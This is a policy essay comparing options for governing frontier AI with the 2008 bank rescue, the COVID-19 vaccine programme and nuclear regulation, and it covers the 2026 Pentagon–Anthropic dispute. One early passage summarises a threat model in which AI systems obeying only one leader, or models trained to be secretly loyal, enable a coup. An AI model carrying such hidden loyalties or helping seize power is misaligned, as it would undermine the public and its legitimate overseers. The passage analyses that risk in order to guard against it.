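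In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought examined merging the Western AGI projects into one. This would end the race between them but might intensify the race with China. It could improve security, but it could also give spies one very valuable target. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project.

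Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how someone could use that power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could replace them and obeyed only the leader would remove this obstacle. Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, or give only a small group access to the best systems for planning and cyberattacks. Executives at a private developer could attempt all of this too, so leaving AI to companies does not remove the danger. But a head of government already commands an army and could combine it with the country's only advanced AI project.

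Their argument is a good reason to prefer several developers under a competent regulator to a single state project, although it depends on systems that do not yet exist and nobody can say how likely such a coup is. Aschenbrenner's worry about spies justifies strict security rules, which a government can impose without owning anything. His case would be stronger if those rules failed, or if companies kept losing control of their models despite close supervision.

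### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Aschenbrenner relies on laws and courts to restrain the government, and a dispute in early 2026 tested both. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks and wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act and to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger.

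Talks failed in February, and The Hill reported that President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon applied the label, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order and the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She reasoned that the Pentagon could stop using Claude if it distrusted the model.

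In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm but gave more weight to the government's interest in choosing its AI suppliers during a military conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the label was lawful.

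The Pentagon had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a military cannot easily plan operations if a supplier may object to a lawful use. But the government could have ended the contract and bought from another company. It also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers, which gave every developer a reason to keep quiet about how the state uses AI.

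Anthropic could refuse and go to court because it was a private company with other sources of income. If the government had owned it, officials could have removed the limits with an internal order, and the public might never have learned that the limits existed. Some employees might have resigned, and others might have spoken to the press, though secrecy laws could have made speaking out a crime.

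A company's contract terms are a poor way to protect citizens from surveillance, because the government can choose a supplier that imposes fewer restrictions. Legislation could bind the military whichever model it uses. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* describes a June bill that would set rules for autonomous weapons and AI surveillance systems. To enforce such rules, Congress would need inspectors who had access to classified systems and whom the president could not dismiss for reporting what they found.

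## What the financial crisis and the pandemic show

Most of the powers in these bills have only been proposed, so evidence about how they would work has to come from other emergencies. In 2008 the US government committed hundreds of billions of dollars to stop a financial panic, and in 2020 it helped get COVID-19 vaccines from the laboratory to the clinic within a year. Officials moved quickly in both crises, and legislators later took away some of the powers those officials had used.

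Four questions help to judge how far such a case applies to AI. The first is who had the expertise, because a government that has to learn the subject from the companies will act more slowly and may be misled. The second is whether people could see the harm, since legislators and the public accept burdens more readily when they can. The third is whether officials already had legal authority, and the fourth is whether they could undo the measure if it proved wrong.

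### Lending under an old law

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could act first in 2008 because Congress had given it an emergency power in 1932. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed it to lend to businesses that could not borrow elsewhere if circumstances were "unusual and exigent" and at least five members of its board agreed. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed made only 123 such loans in the 1930s, worth $1.5 million in total, and no more for about 70 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* quotes a 2002 review that said some people saw the power as "a ticking time bomb of political chicanery".

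The Fed revived lending under Section 13(3) in March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to fail. Another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt on 15 September, and the next day the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. By 1 October the Fed had $559 billion of loans of all kinds outstanding, compared with less than $1 billion a year earlier, according to Labonte (2008). Section 13(3) lending alone peaked at $710 billion in November.

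The Fed could lend this much because it creates money and does not have to ask Congress for any. It also employed thousands of economists, lawyers and bank examiners, and had traded with the big securities dealers for decades.

The old law still left room for dispute. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said he had no legal way to save Lehman because the bank could not offer enough collateral. The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman could have offered enough, and that officials never seriously checked. In other cases, the Fed interpreted its powers broadly. Section 13(3) seems to allow only loans, but the Fed also bought assets through companies it created and controlled.

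### The Treasury's three-page request

Central bank loans help a firm that is short of cash, but they do not restore a firm whose losses have wiped out its capital. On 20 September the Treasury asked Congress for money to deal with those losses. The Treasury Department's three-page *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary hold up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets at a time, bought on whatever terms he chose. He would have reported to Congress within three months and then twice a year. No court or agency could have reviewed his decisions. The authority would mostly have ended after two years.

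The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* noted that the sum was about 5% of the country's annual output and that the powers had almost no precedent. Senators soon demanded court review, as Iafolla (2008) reported in *Senators Want Court Review Of Bailout*. After a week of negotiation, party leaders brought a much longer bill to the House, which rejected it on 29 September by 228 to 205. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fell 8.8% that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). The Senate passed a new version two days later by 74 to 25. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day, 13 days after the Treasury had sent its draft.

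The negotiators had put oversight of the Treasury into the bill before the House rejected it, so the rejection did not force the Treasury to accept oversight. Webel and Murphy (2009) explain in *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* that the second bill was the original plan plus some additions, such as higher deposit insurance and an extension of temporary tax breaks. The fall in share prices and the tax breaks probably did more than the oversight to win the 58 extra votes.

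The final law, the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and released its money in stages. The Treasury could use $250 billion at once, and another $100 billion when the president certified that it was necessary. It could use the last $350 billion unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval within 15 days, and the president could veto that resolution. Like the National Emergencies Act, the law let the power continue unless Congress stopped it. But it also made it hard for party leaders to avoid a vote, and in January 2009 the Senate defeated such a resolution by 52 to 42.

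The Treasury had to report every 30 days and publish the price of each purchase within two business days. Copeland (2008), in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*, lists four overseers: a board of senior officials, a Congressional Oversight Panel, a special inspector general and the head of the GAO. The Treasury secretary sat on the board that reviewed his decisions but could not chair it. Courts could overturn arbitrary decisions, but the U.S. Code's *Judicial review and related matters* (2019) bars injunctions against the main programmes except to remedy a breach of the Constitution. A bank's rivals could therefore seldom stop its rescue by suing.

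### Changing the plan in eleven days

The Treasury had asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets. On 14 October it announced that it would instead put up to $250 billion into banks by buying their shares. By January 2009 it had spent or committed about $350 billion. Webel and Murphy found that none of this had gone through the planned asset auctions.

Giving banks capital was a better use of the money than buying their bad assets. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital for every $100 of assets. If the government buys one of its mortgages at the market price, the bank swaps the mortgage for cash and its capital stays the same. If the government puts in $1 of new capital, the bank can absorb another $1 of losses or, at the same ratio, hold $12.50 more in assets. Buying bad assets would raise a bank's capital only if the government overpaid for them, and nobody knew what they were worth.

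The Treasury could change course because Congress had widened its definition of "troubled assets" to include any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary considered necessary for financial stability. He only had to consult the Fed's chairman and notify Congress. Under a narrower law, he would have had to return to Congress in the middle of the panic. But the wide definition also helped President Bush offer loans to carmakers without Congress's agreement. In December a bill to authorise such loans failed in the Senate, and eight days later Bush offered General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from TARP, a programme for financial institutions.

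### What the rescue cost

The rescue cost the budget far less than officials had feared. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) calculated in its final report that TARP paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion. Support for financial institutions made a net gain of $9 billion, even after a loss of $15 billion on AIG. Aid to the car industry lost $12 billion, and the mortgage programmes cost $31 billion, mostly in grants. The Fed earned more than $30 billion on its emergency loans and had no losses.

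These figures leave out the risk that taxpayers took. Deborah Lucas, an economist at MIT, included it and put the cost of all the crisis-era bailouts at about $500 billion, most of it for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to MIT Sloan, she found that the main winners were the unsecured creditors of large financial firms, probably mostly big institutional investors.

Judgements of TARP's results also depend on which of its goals are considered. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) found that TARP gave critical support when market confidence was in "freefall" but did much less for home values, retirement savings and economic growth, which the Act was also meant to protect. The economist Joseph Stiglitz (2011) testified that TARP was a "dismal failure" in its ultimate aims. The panel accepted in its final report that the country had avoided a second Great Depression,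 but TARP was one of several programmes running at once, so how much it contributed is unclear.

Some of the harm came later. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) observed that small banks were still paying more to borrow than very large ones, because lenders assumed that the government would rescue the large ones again. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, add that perceived unfairness and evidence of corruption also did harm. For example, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012) that banks with political connections were more likely to get capital. Calomiris and Khan suggest designing any future programme in advance, when judgements can be more careful and less political.

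### Public anger and the limits of 2010

In March 2009 AIG, which the government had rescued, paid about $165 million in bonuses to the division whose trades had nearly ruined it. The following year Utah's Republicans refused to renominate Senator Robert Bennett, partly because he had voted for TARP. The Oversight Panel warned that the programme's stigma "may make it politically impossible to take similar rescue actions in the future". *The Benefits of TARP*, from the libertarian Independent Institute, welcomed that prospect.

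The warning turned out to be too strong. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a pandemic relief bill that included at least $454 billion to support Fed lending. People did not blame companies for the virus the way they had blamed banks for the crash, which suggests that the anger of 2009 was at least partly about who received the money.

Congress did, however, restrict the Fed through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which barred emergency loans designed to save a single firm and required the Treasury secretary to approve every lending programme. The Fed must give congressional committees the borrowers' names and the amounts within seven days, and publish the details a year after a programme closes. The Federal Reserve's (2015) rule on these limits required each programme to be open to at least five borrowers and to charge more than the normal market rate, so that firms would leave it when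 they could.

Legislators have since argued about whether this went far enough. Jeb Hensarling, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, said that Dodd-Frank had failed to rein in the Fed. Janet Yellen, its chair at the time, replied that his stricter bill would essentially end the Fed's ability to act in a crisis. The pandemic doesn't fully support either view. The Fed opened six programmes under the new limits in March 2020, so the limits had not made it slow. But that November the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend several programmes that the Fed wanted to keep, which shows that the approval rule also gives a political appointee a veto.

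### Operation Warp Speed

The health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to obtain a COVID-19 vaccine. They backed six candidates based on three technologies. If each candidate had an independent 40% chance of success, there was about a 95% chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.6^6).

A company normally waits for its trials to succeed before it pays for large-scale production. Operation Warp Speed paid several companies to manufacture doses during the trials, even though the government might have had to throw the doses away if the trials failed. It also promised to buy vaccines that worked. Pfizer took no federal money for development, but in July it won a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The order guaranteed Pfizer a customer if it succeeded, without making taxpayers pay for a failure.

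The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The companies had still tested both on tens of thousands of volunteers, because the programme saved time mainly by running manufacturing and trials at the same time. Much of the work predated the programme. Government scientists had studied the spike protein of related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose two months before the programme began. Congress had created the FDA's emergency authorisation power in 2004, and in 2006 it set up an agency to buy drugs and vaccines for health emergencies.

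The government spent more than $10 billion on the six candidates and wasted some of it. Sanofi and GSK's vaccine came too late to matter, and the FDA never authorised AstraZeneca's. Congressional investigators later found that quality failures at a contractor's Baltimore factory had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine. These losses were small compared with the cost of a few more months of the pandemic.

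Vaccinating people was slower. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a dose by then. States had to run the vaccinations and had received little money for them. Similarly, a quick decision in Washington about AI does not help grid operators who have nobody to install the repairs.

Speed also worried people. Pew found that the share of Americans who said they would definitely or probably take a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, while President Trump was suggesting that one might be ready before the November election. In October, over White House objections, the FDA published a requirement that companies follow at least half their volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. By November, 60% of Americans were willing to take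 a vaccine. The FDA had shown publicly that it would wait for evidence, but good trial results had also come out by then, so we cannot credit the recovery to the agency alone.

### One faulty test

The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) did worse with the first American test for the virus. The FDA authorised it on 4 February 2020, and the CDC began sending kits to public laboratories. Within days, many laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results. CDC scientists later traced the problems to contamination and a design flaw.

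The CDC's faulty test need not have caused much delay, since university and hospital laboratories could make their own tests and normally did so without asking the FDA. But once the government had declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get its authorisation first, and few could do the paperwork quickly. The emergency rules therefore made testing harder for everyone except the CDC. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories use the CDC kit without the bad component, and three days later it let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorisation. By then the virus had been spreading for weeks around Seattle, where researchers on a flu study had found a case by testing samples without approval.

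South Korea avoided this bottleneck. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it had changed its law so that officials could quickly authorise commercial tests in an emergency. In late January 2020 officials met test makers and asked them to start work. The first company's test was approved on 4 February, the same day as the CDC's.

The FDA had good reason to be cautious, because inaccurate tests can send infected people home. But it mistakenly required every laboratory to get approval while relying on a single supplier of tests. The MONITOR Act would reduce the risk of a similar failure for frontier models by using several independent testing organisations. A law that made CAISI the only permitted tester would repeat the FDA's mistake, since one faulty test could delay every release or let every dangerous model pass.

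### Trust and infection in 177 countries

Before the pandemic, experts ranked countries by how well they had prepared for one, and the United States came first. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 Lancet paper by a large group led by Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and others, compared such rankings with how countries fared. It estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and adjusted them for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as the age of the population. The preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates.

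COVID-19 infection rates were lower in countries where people trusted their government, and lower still where they trusted each other. If these links were causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have cut them by about 40%. The difference fits Levi's view that people comply when they expect others to comply.

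The study cannot show that trust prevented infections. The researchers compared whole countries, so they could not see whether the more trusting people were the ones who avoided the virus. Countries with more trust may also have better sick pay or less crowded housing. Most infections never appeared in official counts, so the researchers had to estimate them with a model. The study also does not show that preparation is useless, because the rankings may have measured it badly.

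The finding applies only partly to AI. Slowing a virus required billions of people to change their behaviour, while holding back a model requires one company to obey. Public trust would matter more once a model had spread beyond the company's control and officials needed millions of people to install updates or stop using a product.

### Pandemic measures in court

On 5 November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered companies with at least 100 employees to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million workers. OSHA issued it under a 1970 law that lets it set emergency standards against grave workplace dangers without the usual public comment.

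The Supreme Court blocked the rule on 13 January 2022 by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that Congress had let the agency regulate dangers at work, not a general risk that people also face at home and at sports events. It noted that OSHA had issued just nine emergency standards before, six of which were challenged in court and only one of those fully upheld. The dissenting justices answered that the virus spreads easily in workplaces and that the agency knew far more about this than judges did.

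The same day, the Court allowed another mandate by five votes to four. It covered about ten million workers at health facilities that take federal money, and Congress had expressly let the health secretary set conditions to protect patients there. Both cases involved the same virus and vaccine, so the rulings differed mainly because one statute fitted its mandate more closely. On that reasoning, a clear law about frontier models would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a new use of export controls.

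A measure with weak legal support can still last a long time. In September 2020 the CDC banned many evictions under a 1944 law whose examples of permitted measures include fumigation and pest extermination. The Supreme Court did not end the ban until August 2021.

State legislatures reacted to the pandemic much as Congress had reacted to the bank rescue. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened health officials' powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Some only required elected politicians to approve long restrictions, which is reasonable. Others limited officials' power to require masks or quarantine, and those limits will also apply in a worse outbreak.

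### Applying the four questions to AI

In both crises, officials acted fastest where they already had a legal power and people who knew how to use it. Their wide discretion later provoked a backlash, and legislators withdrew some of it. The evidence that discretion caused the backlash is weaker, because a long recession and a deadly pandemic would have made people angry under any rules. Neither case quite fits Posner and Vermeule's theory that Congress simply gives a frightened executive most of what it asks for. Congress granted the Treasury its $700 billion but refused its request to bar court review.

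| | Bank rescue, 2008 | Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | Dangerous frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had the expertise?** | Central bank and regulators, as well as the banks | Government scientists and companies | Mostly the developer |
| **Could people see the harm?** | Yes, in failed firms and falling share prices | Yes, in deaths and full hospitals | Perhaps not before release |
| **Did legal authority exist?** | Partly, and Congress added the rest in 13 days | Yes | Only powers meant for other purposes |
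| **Could officials undo the measure?** | Mostly, by selling shares and ending loans | They could stop buying, but not reverse a vaccination | They can end a delay, but nobody can recall published weights |

The comparison with central banks fails mainly because AI agencies have less expertise. The Fed had examined banks for decades and collected their accounts in a standard form, and it still underestimated the danger in 2007. CAISI is small and sees only what developers choose to show it, so it is not ready for the Fed's wide discretion. Legislators could instead expand an AI agency's powers as its capacity grows, much as the 2008 Act released money in stages.

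In both crises, people could also see the harm before officials asked them to make sacrifices. House members changed their votes after watching share prices collapse. In the Monday case, officials would have to act before any harm was visible. The FDA's choice in October 2020 is therefore a more useful precedent than the votes in Congress, because the agency announced in advance what evidence it would require.

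Another difference is that banks and vaccine makers received money, so most had good reason to cooperate, whereas a developer that has to withhold a model loses money. Its position is closer to that of the employers who challenged OSHA. Operation Warp Speed is therefore poor evidence that a government can restrain AI companies quickly, though it is better evidence that a government can pay for defences quickly. For example, officials could pay several security firms to start finding and repairing weaknesses in grid software now, before anyone knows which model will be able to exploit those weaknesses.

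The strongest case for acting early on AI is that officials can reverse a delay, but this holds only if they do not keep renewing it. To discourage renewals, Congress could adapt the Fed's disclosure rules and require an agency to give its evidence to a committee within seven days, then publish it once operators had fixed the weakness. The Fed's one-year wait after a programme closes would be too long for models that become outdated in months.

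## What the control of nuclear energy shows

The bank rescue and the vaccine programme were temporary, but nuclear energy raises the longer-term question of whether a dangerous technology should belong to the state or to private companies. The United States has tried both. In 1946 Congress gave a federal commission a near-monopoly on nuclear energy, and in 1954 it let companies build reactors under licence. This history has become the usual comparison in arguments about who should control AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Critics object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful as a warning, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

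Nuclear technology also began under government control, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost the US government about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Companies such as DuPont ran some of the plants, but the government paid for and owned them, along with the uranium and most of the knowledge. Congress therefore only had to decide which part of the state would control what the state already had. To nationalise frontier AI, Congress would have to take models from the companies that paid for them, and the staff could resign. Of the four questions used to judge the earlier crises, the one about expertise has opposite answers for the two technologies, because most nuclear experts in 1945 worked for the government, while most AI experts today work for developers.

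### How civilians won control in 1946

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Truman administration backed the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. The bill would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over nuclear research and let military officers serve on it. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the American Physical Society. The House Military Affairs Committee at first held only one day of hearings on the bill.

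Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled. They formed a federation, lobbied Congress and wrote for newspapers. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. But Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, while many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did not.

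Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut set up a special committee and held daily hearings. On 20 December he introduced a rival bill that put full-time civilian commissioners in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and it gave the military too small a role.

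The scientists had no mandate from voters, and they had a professional interest in being free to publish. They were persuasive partly because they understood the technology and were criticising their own employer. Most usefully, they moved the decision from a bill drafted in private to a committee that heard both sides in public. In Scharpf and Schmidt's terms, the resulting law had better throughput legitimacy than the May–Johnson bill would have, and its input legitimacy came from an elected Congress.

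The scientists won civilian control but lost on secrecy. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic information, which strengthened Groves's side. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August, created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Information about weapons and the production of fissionable material became "restricted data" no matter who discovered it, so a physicist could break the law by publishing his own ideas. Passing on such data with intent to harm the country could carry the death penalty, a harsher punishment than any in the bill the scientists had defeated.

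Secrecy also misled Congress. Congress stopped the AEC from sharing most nuclear information with Britain, unaware that President Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill cooperation during and after the war. Legislators could make a similar mistake if they write an AI law without seeing the government's secret framework for reviewing models.

### One agency with two tasks

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) called a "nuclear power race". A new Atomic Energy Act ended the government's monopoly and told the AEC to encourage a commercial industry. The agency also had to protect the public from that industry's hazards while continuing to make nuclear weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these tasks proved incompatible within one agency.

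The conflict was already clear in 1956, when a group of electricity companies wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The agency refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, then approved construction by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted in favour because he did not want to delay an important programme, admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do." In 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody outside the plant was harmed.

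Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead required the experts to publish their reports on reactor applications and required the AEC to hold public hearings. It attached these reforms to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government insurance to the $60 million that private insurers would provide for each reactor. General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant unless Congress passed such a law.

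The reforms did not give the AEC enough staff. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection caseload increased about sevenfold, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50%. Each employee therefore had almost five times as much work, and the average construction permit review grew from about a year to more than 18 months. Companies complained about the delays while proposing larger reactors that were harder to assess.

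Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 then suggested that emergency cooling might fail in an accident. In a model with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The model differed too much from a real reactor to settle the question. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, because it feared licensing delays and wanted support for a new type of reactor. When the results came out, the AEC lost more credibility than it probably would have if it had been honest about the uncertainty.

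In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made a "mockery" of a new environmental law in its rules for licensing power plants. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency would now act as a "referee serving the public interest". He came too late to save the AEC, and President Ford signed a law splitting it on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the AEC's two successors to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over research and development. Critics of nuclear power wanted a stricter regulator, but the oil crisis had given President Nixon a reason to want faster licensing.

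Walker and Wellock worked as historians for the NRC, so they had some reason to be kind to its predecessor's staff. They say that the AEC's regulators often imposed strict requirements over the industry's protests, and that public distrust of government during the Vietnam War also hurt the agency. If they are right, an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry can lose the public's trust even when many of its safety staff are conscientious, because outsiders cannot tell which decisions officials made for safety and which they made to help the industry.

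American policy on AI is close to repeating this arrangement. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set up CAISI in June 2025, he asked it both to test models for security risks and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The three main bills in Congress would also put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business. Congress could give the regulator its own budget and commissioners with fixed terms, and leave promotion to the rest of the department. The staffing objection from the 1950s still partly applies, because few people can test a frontier model. But the regulator could use another agency's laboratories and computers without being run by the same person.

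Separating regulation from promotion does not solve the problem permanently. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found in 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' demands for electricity are putting unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators to relax established safety principles. The institute is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but regulators do face pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation standards and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

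### The industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor. The control panel confused the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Almost no radioactive iodine escaped, and Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer caused by the accident. But about 144,000 people left their homes, and for the first time a national survey found more opponents than supporters of new plants.

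A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. Operators there noticed in time, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. After the 1979 accident, the NRC issued no full-power operating licences until August 1980. Utilities saw that one careless competitor might ruin them all, and before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants.

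In the best-known account of how this worked, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees calls it "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry hold each other to shared standards. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant. The team compares the plant with the best in the industry, while the NRC enforces the legal minimum. INPO still borrows much of its expertise from the industry. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that it has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

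The results go to the company's chief executive. INPO also compares plants at private meetings of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face people whose businesses the plant is endangering. Utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of cleaning them up. It requires INPO membership, and a poor rating can raise a plant's premium.

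Peer pressure has worked best when the NRC has backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not improve enough. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh report on the company's management, and the president and chairman both left within months. The owner made such drastic changes only after the shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

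INPO does not publish its ratings or inspection reports because it believes utilities will disclose more if the public cannot read what they say. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports it had received in confidence. This secrecy may well improve safety, much as removing names encourages pilots to report near misses. But people living near a plant cannot see its rating, so INPO could not replace a regulator that publishes its findings and answers to Congress.

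### How much INPO achieved

The absence of a comparable nuclear accident in the United States since INPO began is weaker evidence for INPO than it seems, though supporters often cite it. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have run for roughly 4,500 since. If the risk had always been one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, there would have been about a 10% chance of at least one by 1979 and about a one-in-three chance of none afterwards. Some luck could therefore explain the record without any improvement in safety.

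Frequent events give better evidence than rare ones. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. Both changes suggest better maintenance and operation, though a plant can run reliably for years with a serious hidden fault.

These improvements were not all due to INPO. The NRC also tightened operator training after 1979, promoted the use of simulators and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. Much of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when states began opening electricity markets to competition and specialist companies began buying plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that these changes increased reactors' output by about 10%. The steep fall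 in shutdowns came earlier and is easier to attribute to INPO, but the NRC's changes could also explain it.

Researchers dispute whether every new safety rule helped. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that each added device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create new hazards. The metal that blocked coolant in the reactor near Detroit came from a liner that engineers had added for safety. *Testing the NRC* (2019) says there was still no full-length study of the NRC as a regulator, which makes it hard to compare the NRC's contribution with INPO's.

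Both organisations missed a serious fault at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the early warning in 1977. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. Having two sets of inspectors is less of a safeguard if both rely on what the same company tells them.

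Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The commission warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but the industry still set up its new safety centre within the institute.

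### Whether AI companies could do the same

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to argue that industry bodies can help make frontier AI safer. One such body is the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded in 2023. Four conditions made cooperation easier for INPO, and AI only partly meets them.

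There are few frontier developers, so a small inspection body could visit all of them often. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the enormous cost of equipment and energy should make frontier development easier to monitor than ordinary software. But the American utilities that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another without learning how to take its business. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI's training methods would learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need more permanent staff and fewer borrowed from developers. It would also cover only the companies that joined, which might not include Chinese developers or publishers of open-weight models.

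Even in nuclear power, new companies may stay out of the industry's own safety body, INPO. INPO reports that every organisation with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member. But Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) reported in April that several reactor startups were reluctant to join. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to do so (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident may find its lessons less persuasive.

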